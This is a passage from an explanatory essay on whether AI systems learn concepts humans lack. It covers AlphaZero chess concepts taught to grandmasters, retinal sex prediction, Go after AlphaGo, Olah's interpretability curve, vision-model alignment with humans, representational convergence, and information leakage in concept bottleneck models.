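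Differences in puzzle difficulty are less of a concern because the researchers, though they did not match the two phases for difficulty, assigned the puzzles at random. With so few puzzles, chance could still have made the third phase easier for some players, but it was equally likely to make it harder. This adds noise to the results without biasing them toward improvement.

Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero creates a different problem, because a position can have several good moves and some of AlphaZero's choices may only reflect a preference among them. In the Ruy Lopez, for example, retrained copies of the network settled on different moves that experts consider about equally good. A player who learned to predict such preferences would score higher without playing better. The researchers reduced this risk when they looked for concepts by dropping pairs of lines that AlphaZero's search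 rated about equally. They could also have graded each answer by how much the move lowers the expected result according to another strong engine. Good alternatives to AlphaZero's move would then lose little or no credit, and the scores would measure chess strength more directly.

Schut and colleagues call the experiment a "preliminary human study" in the abstract and present it as a proof of concept. They also suspect that external factors such as overthinking affected some answers. A player who has just seen a series of strange solutions may reject a natural move when it is correct. This would lower scores in the third phase, so the other explanations would not all shift the scores in the same direction.

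### A queen sacrifice and the pawn on h6

The researchers describe in some detail one of the concepts on which a player improved. The player solved none of the concept's four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third. This result alone is weak evidence of learning, because someone who solves a quarter of such puzzles on average would solve at least two out of four about 26% of the time.

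In one of the puzzles, White is about to make the ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the center. AlphaZero moves the same bishop two squares further along the diagonal, to g5. Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then goes back to e3. Each side has used one extra move, so White has the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

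The pawn matters because of a line that AlphaZero's search found a few moves later. Black castles, the two sides exchange knights on d4, and White's queen takes the black pawn that ends up there. Black's other knight jumps to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. On move 13, White ignores the threat and captures the knight. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six in total. White has no immediate checkmate and goes on developing pieces. The same sacrifice would lose with the pawn on h7, but Schut and colleagues report that White is better here because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable.

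In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero plays the quiet move 21.Qd2. In one continuation, White sacrifices the b-pawn five moves later, although White's king stands behind it on b1. The grandmaster had missed this plan too. After studying AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster could give good reasons for the queen move, such as protecting the f4 pawn and preparing the b-pawn's advance, but called that advance "not natural".

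The researchers describe the concept behind the two puzzles as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of one's pieces. That description would fit much of good chess, and they admit that the exact link between the examples is unclear.

The preprint also discusses a concept that a player did not learn, even though its example involves king safety, one of the first things that chess students learn about. The move in the example is 18.a4, a pawn advance at the edge of the board. The player had only a few examples and test puzzles, so this failure is weak evidence about whether grandmasters could learn the concept with more time or a better explanation.

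### Missing concepts or missed calculations

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* suggests a simpler explanation for the bishop puzzle. Players often know an idea and even see it in the position, but reject the move because they miss something later in the line. Strong players know that a bishop on g5 can provoke a weakness, but they may have missed that White can leave the queen hanging on move 13. If so, the grandmaster knew the concept but calculated less well than AlphaZero.

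The post also gives a more ordinary reason for playing the bishop to g5. If the bishop goes straight to e3, Black can exchange knights, move the other knight to h5 and then advance the f-pawn, reaching a good position. That advance is less effective once Black's pawn stands on h6. A player could choose AlphaZero's move for this reason without considering the queen sacrifice. The rule about reasoning was perhaps meant for such cases, but here it would penalize sound reasoning.

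Calculation alone can't explain the sacrifice. The line does not end in a forced win, so the player has to judge whether a safer king and more active pieces are worth more than the queen. A simple test would be to show grandmasters the final position, once with the pawn on h6 and once with it on h7, and ask who is better. If they judged both correctly, their difficulty would lie in finding the line. If they thought White was lost in both, they would be missing something about how to evaluate the position. The improvement in the third phase is also some evidence that calculation is not the only difficulty, because an hour of studying examples should not make a grandmaster better at calculating. It could, however, lead the player to calculate moves that would normally seem too strange to consider.

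### New concepts or new combinations of old ones

If the players did learn to evaluate such positions better, they may have learned a new concept, or only that familiar concepts deserve different weights. Schut and colleagues lean towards a view between these two. They write that the discovered concepts often combine known ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles, and that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

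It would be too simple to say that AlphaZero just cares less about material. In the regression by McGrath and colleagues, the weights on the pieces ended up near the values in beginners' books. AlphaZero therefore values the queen much as people do on average, and departs from this in particular positions. A simplified formula for White's prospects shows the difference:

v = w₁m + w₂k + w₃mk

Here m is White's advantage in material and k measures how exposed Black's king is. If w₃ is zero, each concept always counts for the same amount, and a learner only needs the right weights. Otherwise, the value of extra material depends on how exposed the king is. Someone who knows both concepts and both weights well could still misjudge positions where the third term is large. AlphaZero's network is far more complicated than this, but much of what surprised the grandmasters could similarly be unfamiliar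 exceptions to rules they already knew.

Whether the third term is a concept depends partly on the definition. It meets the one Schut and colleagues use, because it is reusable and helps solve a task. They also warn against dismissing a concept because its description sounds familiar. Any description has to use existing words, which will always make an idea resemble the ones people already have. The warning is fair, but it also means that nobody can show a concept is new by describing it in words.

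The researchers' graph linked the concept from the two puzzles to space and recapturing, but those links don't establish that the concept has a clear meaning. Their signs make some sense, since the concept tends to increase White's space and is more likely to appear when White has little of it. But the graph in the preprint contains 29% of all possible links, so any two concepts have a fair chance of being connected. We would expect even a vector with no clear meaning to have a few links to well-known ideas.

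Teaching could provide better evidence of whether existing chess vocabulary captures the concept. If the concept is an exception to a known rule, a coach should be able to state the exception in a sentence or two, and players who hear it should improve about as much as those who study AlphaZero's lines. If only the lines help, the players have probably learned something that the vocabulary does not capture. A study of eye doctors comes close to the first half of this test.

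### Telling sex from photographs of the retina

Neural networks can tell from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, whether a patient is male or female. Eye doctors regularly examine such photographs but cannot do this. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the same source as its training data, and notes that clinicians know of no features that distinguish the sexes.

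In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find such features and teach them. They trained their own network and used it to produce two kinds of pictures. Some highlighted the areas of a photograph that most affected the network's answer. Others were photographs altered to shift that answer towards male or female. The altered "male" images had thicker, more prominent blood vessels and a sharper optic disc, the bright patch where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

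The researchers used these impressions only to form hypotheses. They wrote down 14, for example that male eyes have more branches in their network of blood vessels, and measured the features in 100 new photographs. Nine of the differences were significant. They then tested these nine on another 400 photographs, and five replicated. In male eyes the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

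Next, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such images looked at 100 pairs of photographs, each with one male and one female eye, and picked the male one. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the novices 52.0%, which is close to guessing. Both groups then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation of the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback. When tested again, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the novices 66.2%.

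These results are much firmer evidence of learning than the chess scores. The study also lacked an untrained group, but the correct answers came from patient records, not the network's opinion. Both groups also started at chance, so they had little existing skill for a change of attitude to bring out. Practice with the format can't teach people which eyes are male, but feedback on the practice pairs could.

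That feedback makes it uncertain how much the described features contributed. On the 400 photographs, the male and female averages for the five features differed by only d = 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. If a feature follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both sexes, choosing the eye with the more "male" value gives the right answer in a fraction

Φ(d/√2)

of pairs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the best of the five features this is about 58%. Using all five perfectly would give about 65% if they were independent of each other, but they overlap heavily, since vessels with more branching points also have more branches. Yet people averaged 66%. Perhaps the differences were larger in the test photographs, or people judge the vessels better than the automated measurements do. They may also have picked up something from the practice pairs that nobody had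 described to them.

Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have learned everything the network had learned, because their scores were similar. The network's score, the AUC, is the probability that it rates a random male eye as more male than a random female eye, which is the same choice that people faced. It was 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another. But people and the network could get similar scores by different methods. The researchers confirmed that the five features differ between the sexes, but did not check whether the network relies on them. A network trained on far more photographs reached an AUC of 0.97 in earlier work, so most of the information in the retina remains unexplained.

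The ophthalmologists already had concepts and words for blood vessels, branches and dark areas, but they did not know how these relate to a patient's sex. This gap is smaller than any that Schut and colleagues hoped to find in chess, which may be why the novices learned as well as the experts. Delavari and colleagues compare the task to sorting day-old chicks by sex, a skill that used to take years to learn. Once researchers had described the key feature, novices could soon match professionals. Such features are hard to find but easy to apply. If some of AlphaZero's concepts are like this, a good description could help a grandmaster more than an hour of examples.

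### Go players after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence on a much larger scale, because professionals have studied with superhuman programs for years. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, summarizes three studies of how Go play changed. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of individual moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free deep-learning program came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and leveled off in less than two years at a gain of about two points. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

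Unlike the grandmaster experiment, a study by Shin and colleagues included a group that did not get the teaching. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new program and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. A general trend in the game is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change. The comparison is not perfect, since soldiers may also have less time to practice.

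In other work, published in 2023, Shin and colleagues studied novel moves, those that had not appeared in earlier play. They found that increased novelty was associated with better moves once AI programs were available. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) cites the same research as evidence of a marked rise in new openings between 2018 and 2021, and concludes that AI allowed players to devise strategies that nobody had explored before.

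Players may also have copied many of the new moves directly from the programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) reports that human moves have agreed with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, and suggests that people copy the AI's solutions and pass them on. Once a game leaves the positions a player has studied, a memorized move no longer helps, but an understood idea still does. Results for whole games can reflect both copying and understanding, so they are weaker evidence about whether players learned concepts than the grandmaster experiment, which used new positions for its test.

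Go players could study AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol from March 2016, but their play improved only after they could run a strong program themselves. Although five games are not much to learn from, the delay suggests that people learn more when they can try any position on a program and see how it responds to their own moves. The grandmasters saw only fixed lines. Schut and colleagues propose a future experiment in which players could try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejected them.

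No replication of the grandmaster experiment with other players seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) cites the experiment along with the evidence from Go, and describes games as a rare case in which strategies found by machines have shaped how people solve problems. It also notes that some of the changes in Go openings look less alien against the game's longer history. Players had changed their openings before there was any AI to learn from, so even a large shift after 2016 need not mean they adopted concepts from outside human thought.

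## Whether more capable models move away from human concepts

Grandmasters found some of AlphaZero's plans strange, and AlphaZero is far stronger than they are. One case isn't enough to tell whether AI systems become stranger to people as they become more capable. If they do, each generation will be harder to understand than the last, and methods that describe a model in human terms will work worst on the strongest models.

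### Olah's conjecture

Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, had a theory about whether more capable models move away from human concepts. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah confirmed in the comments that the account was accurate.

The theory describes a curve in how easy models are to interpret as they become more capable. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use muddled versions. As models improve further, their concepts get clearer. Olah's example was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. At around human-level performance, models start to become harder to interpret again because they use concepts that are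 "still crisp but now quite alien". The graph in the post labels this part of the curve "increasingly alien abstractions".

A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, would fall on the curve. Olah could only speculate, but thought it must have abstractions that Go players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. On this view, alien abstractions take more and more work to master, but are very useful to anyone who does. This is a weaker claim than saying that people could never learn them.

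Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, doubted the evidence for the rising part of the curve. Image classifiers seem to use nearly human concepts, but researchers did not know how the networks construct them. Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover. People easily understand their own concepts, for example, but neuroscientists can't identify those concepts from the brain's wiring. So if a study finds no human concepts in a strong model, the model may still use them.

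No single study tests how similarity to human concepts changes across the full range of model capability. Most compare a model's internal representations with measurements from people, and a mismatch can have several causes. People may lack a word for what the model uses, or they may lack the concept. The model may also arrange or weight familiar information differently, in which case only the representations differ.

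### Human concepts in a chess transformer

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts in a chess-playing transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The model has 270 million parameters and 18 layers, and plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers took six concepts, including center control and knight outposts, from a set of positions labeled by experts, and trained probes for them at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15.

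At layers 2 and 5, the better probes were right about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%; guessing would presumably give 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model's thinking becomes less human-like as it gets better at chess.

The experiment does not test whether more capable models move away from human concepts, because it involves one model of fixed strength, and layers 2 and 15 are earlier and later stages of the same computation. Layers near the output have to produce an answer and can discard information that is no longer needed, so a weak player's network might show the same decline. A test of capability has to compare stronger and weaker networks, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero's checkpoints. They found that many human concepts became easier to read as training went on, although a few became harder to read in the last layers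 of the well-trained network.

The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorized openings are useless. The model plays Chess960 far worse than standard chess, closer to amateur level. Experts annotated 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The table gives the accuracy of one type of probe, a sparse concept vector like those Schut and colleagues used, after training on standard chess.

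| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Center control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Pawn play in the center | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |

The abstract puts the drop at 10–20%. Across all three of the paper's probe types, it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, the concept vectors kept about three quarters of their advantage over guessing.

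Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the model relies on memorized patterns. But the drop may be due as much to the probes, which were trained only on standard positions. The most flexible of the three probe types, which could use all of a layer's activations at once, did worst in every comparison, as one would expect if there were too few labeled positions to train it on.

This study measures how easily a simple function can read six known concepts from a network. A low score at layer 15 means the representation there is unlike the human description, but it is not evidence that a concept people lack has replaced it.

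### People's attempts to interpret vision models

Research on vision has tested the rising part of Olah's curve more directly, by asking people to interpret the internals of models of different strength. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine image classifiers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a single unit of a network and nine that weakly activated it, then picked which of two new photos activated it more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 units.

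When the examples were real photos, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, even though the models' own accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photos, ranged from about 60% to 85%. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). When the examples were synthetic images, people did worse on the more accurate models. So the improvement Olah saw between AlexNet and InceptionV1 did not continue, at least for single units.

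Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. Participants can often rule out the wrong photo without understanding the unit. With uninformative examples in place of the strongly activating ones, people still scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, two of the nine models. ResNet-50 had the higher original score, 83% to 80%, but the smaller gain over these baselines, 23 points to 27.

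Colin and colleagues therefore designed two new tasks. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features, only a few active at a time. The hope is that each feature stands for one concept. After seeing examples of a feature, participants either clicked where they expected it in a new photo or described it in words. The study covered six vision transformers. Two were trained on labeled photos, and four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data to serve many purposes.

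On a scale where chance is 50 and a perfect click is 100, people scored 86 on the larger label-trained model and between 71 and 80 on the foundation models, which are about the same size. Their descriptions of the foundation models' features also agreed less with one another. People felt most confident about DINOv2, the model on which their clicks were least accurate.

The data can't establish the paper's conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to capability. For classifying images and dividing them into regions, all six correlations between a model's performance and the three interpretability measures are negative, from −0.48 to −0.77. None is statistically significant, but with only six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to pass the usual test. The study could easily have missed a real decline in interpretability among more capable models.

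Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may do well partly because they develop "superhuman" features, which work for the task but make little sense to people. There are more ordinary explanations for why people find these features hard to understand. Labels are human category names, so training on them pushes a model towards things that people name. The foundation models' features also tend to spread over larger parts of the photo, and models with more concentrated features had higher click scores (a rank correlation of 0.91). People would find it hard to point to a feature that means "indoors", even though they know the concept. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 79.6, compared with 71 for its predecessor DINOv2.

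This study comes closer than the others to separating missing words from missing concepts. Someone who lacks only a word for a feature should still be able to click on it. But people mostly clicked poorly on the same models whose features they described poorly, so missing words are probably not the main difficulty. The participants may have lacked the concepts or needed more than a few examples. Olah's theory is about people who put in a great deal of effort, while these participants were crowd workers in a session of 10 to 13 minutes.

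### Vision models and human vision

Thomas Serre's group at Brown University has compared models with people in another way, by asking which parts of a photo each relies on. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used an online game in which players reveal the parts of a photo that matter most for recognizing the object. The clicks of many players give a map of each photo. For a model, the researchers calculated how strongly each pixel affects its decision. Their alignment score is

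ρ(human map, model map) / ρ(human map, human map)

where ρ is a rank correlation. The denominator compares the maps of two groups of players and comes to 0.66, so a model that agreed with people as well as they agree with each other would score 100%.

Of 84 models, DenseNet121 was the best aligned, at 38%. Alignment fell among more accurate models. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, was only 22% aligned, about the same as a model with 63% accuracy. All of these scores are low. A single average map, which mostly marks the center of the photo, did at least as well as half of the models.

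*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports the same reversal for brain recordings. The study used each model's activations to predict how neurons respond in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a region involved in recognizing objects. Predictions improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where the best models explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, predictions got worse. In a second set of recordings, a 2023 model that outperforms people at classifying images predicted the neurons' responses no better than a small 2019 model.

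The rise and fall resembles Olah's curve, although the fall seems to begin before models reach human accuracy. The theory fits less well with how the accurate models differ from people. According to Linsley and colleagues, these models use cues such as background textures and watermarks, which people have concepts for but don't use to recognize a shovel. Because the difference is partly in which cues are used, the maps and neural recordings are evidence of dissimilar representations but not of missing concepts.

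Higher accuracy does not require models to diverge from humans. Fel and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalizes a model when its map differs from the human one. The four networks they trained this way were both better aligned with humans and more accurate than ordinary versions of the same networks. The usual training appears to produce divergence when nothing in the objective discourages it.

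Other groups have found that better models resemble the brain more. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compared 594 vision models with brain recordings and found a correlation of 0.53 between ImageNet accuracy and brain alignment. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), larger DINOv3 models predicted brain responses better, but the score rose only from 0.096 for the smallest model to 0.107 for the largest.

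The first of these results is compatible with a reversal. The correlation across all models can be positive even if alignment rises steeply among weak models and declines gradually among strong ones. The result also depends on the measure. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports that larger vision transformers align less with people's judgments of how images look. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that very different models get nearly the same brain scores, and that on one common measure the best models match a human brain at least as well as another human brain does. Small differences in score among top models are therefore weak evidence of which is more human-like.

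### Reading times and invisible image features

An older finding often cited as evidence of divergence is that larger language models predict human reading times less well than smaller ones (Oh and Schuler, 2023, *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?*). People take longer to read unexpected words, and researchers can estimate how unexpected a word is from a model's surprisal, −log₂ P(word | preceding text). The larger models were too good at predicting rare words, such as names, on which human readers slow down. A model trained on far more text than any person reads will predict such words better, even if it has exactly the same concepts as people. The result therefore shows that the models' predictions differ from those of human readers, but it isn't evidence that the models have words or concepts that people lack.

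*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes work that controlled for the larger number of activations that larger language models provide for fitting brain recordings. With that control, the larger models' earlier apparent advantage in fitting the recordings shrank or even reversed.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) provides better evidence of something that people lack. Ilyas and colleagues altered photos very slightly so that a classifier would mistake, say, a dog for a cat, and then labeled the altered photo "cat". To a person, every label in the collection looked wrong. A new network trained only on this collection still classified ordinary, correctly labeled photos far better than chance. The tiny alterations must have contained patterns that people cannot see but that help tell cats from dogs.

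Such patterns are reusable and help with a task, so they arguably count as machine-only concepts under Schut and colleagues' definition. But the networks were ordinary classifiers of their time, and the experiment did not compare weak models with strong ones. It therefore shows that models can use information outside human perception, but not that they use more of it as they improve.

### Convergence between models

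*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for convergence. It proposes that as networks improve, they approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the real world. The shadows correspond to data such as photos and text.

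Activations in two networks can't be compared directly, because the first number in one may not correspond to anything in particular in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network treated as similar. They ran photos through a vision model and the matching Wikipedia captions through a language model. For each photo-caption pair, they found the ten nearest neighbors in each model and calculated what share the two lists had in common. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors agreed with those of the vision models.

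The agreement reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means the models shared between one and two neighbors in ten. With 1,024 items, chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the models clearly share some structure. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They give three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations can serve many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. And networks tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. For one family of training methods they also derive what the shared representation would be. These methods teach a network f to tell whether two observations a and b tend to occur together, and with ideal training

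f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

The right-hand side depends only on how often things occur together. If photos and captions each recorded every event completely, these frequencies would be the same for both, and a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities. But real observations lose information. As examples, Huh and colleagues mention the experience of a total solar eclipse, which words may not capture, and a belief in free speech, which is hard to photograph.

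### Objections to the evidence for convergence

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) weakened some of the evidence by showing that larger models can look more alike for statistical reasons. For similarity measures that compare all pairs of items at once, the score expected by chance grows with the number of activations in a layer. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck.

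To correct for both effects, they shuffle the items so that captions no longer belong to their photos and repeat the whole calculation many times. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffled runs exceed, a raw score s becomes

max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

The correction lowered the correlation between language model capability and centered kernel alignment, a standard global measure, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the overlap of nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors, but that there is little evidence of agreement on the overall layout.

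That conclusion is still disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can itself remove a trend, so global convergence remains possible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between local and global agreement is hard to interpret.

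Even real agreement may cover only part of what a model does. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they agree mainly in the layers that process the input. Similarly, the chess transformer's early layers matched human concepts better than its late ones. The language models agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Untrained networks were more alike than trained ones (0.864 compared with 0.612), so some of the similarity must come from shared architecture.

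A larger gap in the argument about human concepts is that all these studies compare models only with other models. Two superhuman chess programs could agree perfectly on a concept that no human player has. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that agreement between models does not show that they represent a single underlying reality, and it shows even less about whether people represent the same one. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts. This would close the gap, but the hypothesis needs evidence of its own.

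Huh and colleagues offer some evidence that models resemble people, since the distances between colors that a model learns from text or photos are close to those people perceive. They also recognize that developers often aim for human-like systems, which could produce convergence towards people even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They expect systems built for a single purpose to be exceptions, because such systems can take shortcuts that would not work elsewhere. AlphaZero, which masters one game at a time and provides the best evidence of machine-only concepts, may be one of these exceptions, so the hypothesis gives no firm basis for predicting what concepts it will learn.

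### Automatic convergence

A stronger view, which Hewitt and colleagues call "automatic convergence" and reject, holds that scale will eventually remove the difference between human and machine concepts. In a few years, language models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing good poetry, code and emails. The set of concepts that people and machines share must have grown, and anyone who extrapolates this trend will expect the remaining gap to close.

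The extrapolation doesn't account for the fact that a model's shared concepts and its machine-only concepts can both increase. Suppose a model has 100 concepts and shares 60 of them with people, while its successor has 300 and shares 120. The overlap has doubled, but the machine-only concepts have increased from 40 to 180. A user who tests the successor on human tasks will notice only the larger overlap.

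Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed as machines approached human performance, but that superhuman machines will probably widen it, because by definition people do not yet know how to do what such machines do. This prediction matches Olah's curve, but the reason they give does not establish it, because a system can outperform people through speed, memory or a longer search without using new concepts. Even when it does have a new idea, people may pick it up once they have seen it.

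Developers can also influence the outcome. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), models with human concepts built into their architecture scored better on measures of interpretability as training compute increased. This is evidence against the idea that every kind of model must move away from human concepts as it becomes more capable. It does not support the idea that models converge on human concepts automatically, since the designers built these models to be interpretable.

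### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results in computer science relied on. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. It said that for some constant δ > 0, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(δn) steps on the hardest cases. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

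A system had thus done something no person had managed, and experts could soon restate the argument in their own way. This counts against the assumption that superhuman results must be unintelligible. At least for this result, people had the words to express the argument and the ability to learn it.

A published proof reveals little about the concepts inside the model that found it. A proof has to be written in human terms to be accepted, and the checking program, Lean, accepts only steps that follow from stated definitions and rules. If the model found the algorithm using an idea it could not express this way, the published argument would show no trace of that idea. AlphaZero, by contrast, can play a winning chess move without justifying it. Mathematical results therefore look more human than chess moves, whether or not the systems behind them think in more human ways.

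Proofs can still be evidence of new concepts, because a proof may introduce new definitions. If mathematicians adopted a definition that an AI system had invented and used it to solve unrelated problems, that definition would be a reusable unit of knowledge that people had lacked. The simpler proofs might be evidence against new concepts, if they reach the same result without the model's own definitions.

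## What a named concept layer does when a needed concept is missing

When a task needs a concept that a concept bottleneck model has no named unit for, the model can lose accuracy, carry the missing information in its named units, or carry it in an extra unnamed channel.

### Missing information in bits

A set of concepts is incomplete if the input still helps to predict the answer once someone knows the true value of every concept in the set. Information theory can measure this gap. Entropy, written H, expresses uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit of it. If Y is the answer, X the input and C the true values of the named concepts, the missing information is

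I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C)

H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the concepts C are known. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the whole input were also known, since no extra concept could remove it. A concept set is incomplete when the difference is above zero. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that most concept-based models implicitly assume the difference is close to zero.

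Suppose a model has to answer yes or no about a photo, and the right answer is yes only if the photo has both property A and property U. Each property appears in half of all photos, independently of the other. People have a word and labels for A, but not for U.

The answer is always no when A is absent and depends on U when A is present, so anyone who knows only A has to guess in the second case. Their best accuracy is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. Knowing A removes 0.31 of the answer's 0.81 bits of uncertainty, leaving ½ × 1 = 0.5 bit. But it doesn't improve accuracy, because someone who always answers no is also right 75% of the time.

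### Lost accuracy

If the layer outputs exactly 1 for photos with A and exactly 0 for the rest, the model can't do better than 75%, no matter how long it trains. *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that the same kind of loss can occur in any task that depends strongly on unknown concepts.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a real case, using images of ten kinds of clothing and eight concepts such as tops and shoes. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as tops, and no other concept on the list tells them apart. A simple classifier given the true value of every concept was right 60% of the time. One version of the paper's own model, in which the prediction for each kind of clothing can depend only on the concepts relevant to it, scored 57%. An unrestricted network scored 93%.

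### Leakage through the named concepts

Many bottleneck models output a score between 0 and 1 for each concept and pass the score itself to the second part of the model, f. The score can therefore carry more information than the concept's name covers. Suppose the layer outputs 0.05 for photos without A, 0.90 for photos with A but not U, and 0.99 for photos with both. Anyone who takes a score above 0.5 to mean that A is present will read A, the model's only concept, correctly every time. If f answers yes only when the score is above 0.95, the model's answer will also be right on every photo. But it would be wrong to say that the model answers yes because A is present, since half the photos with A get a no.

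Ordinary training encourages this leak. When the two parts train together, they minimize a weighted sum of the errors on the answer and on the concepts. Error is usually measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. Outputting 0.90 instead of 0.99 therefore raises the concept error by ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.095, on a quarter of the photos, which averages 0.024 across all of them. The leak lowers the answer error by 0.5 bit, which is 0.35 in the same units. Leaking therefore reduces the weighted sum unless concept errors count about 15 times as much as answer errors, and a smaller gap between the two scores would add even less concept error. Training the two parts separately prevents the leak, because f then learns only from the true labels, 0 and 1.

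Now suppose a person sees A in a photo and sets its score to 1, even though the model had already detected A correctly. The new score is above 0.95 whether or not U is present, so every photo with A that is edited this way gets a yes. If the person enters the true value of A for all photos, accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) similarly concludes from tests on real images that leakage harms the use of concepts far more than their detection.

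An ordinary bottleneck model behaved this way on the clothing task. It predicted the concepts with 97% accuracy, and its task accuracy was 91%, 31 points above what the true concepts support. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced its concept scores with the true values, its task accuracy fell to about 60%.

Information can also leak through irrelevant concepts. Neither a T-shirt nor a pullover is a shoe, but a model could distinguish them by giving T-shirts a shoe score of 0.01 and pullovers 0.03. The version that scored 57% also used scores between 0 and 1, but it blocked leaks through irrelevant concepts. When the researchers removed that restriction, accuracy rose to between 68% and 90%, depending on the model's other constraints, which suggests that much of the information had leaked this way. For this reason, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports one leakage score for extra information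 about the answer and another for extra information about other concepts.

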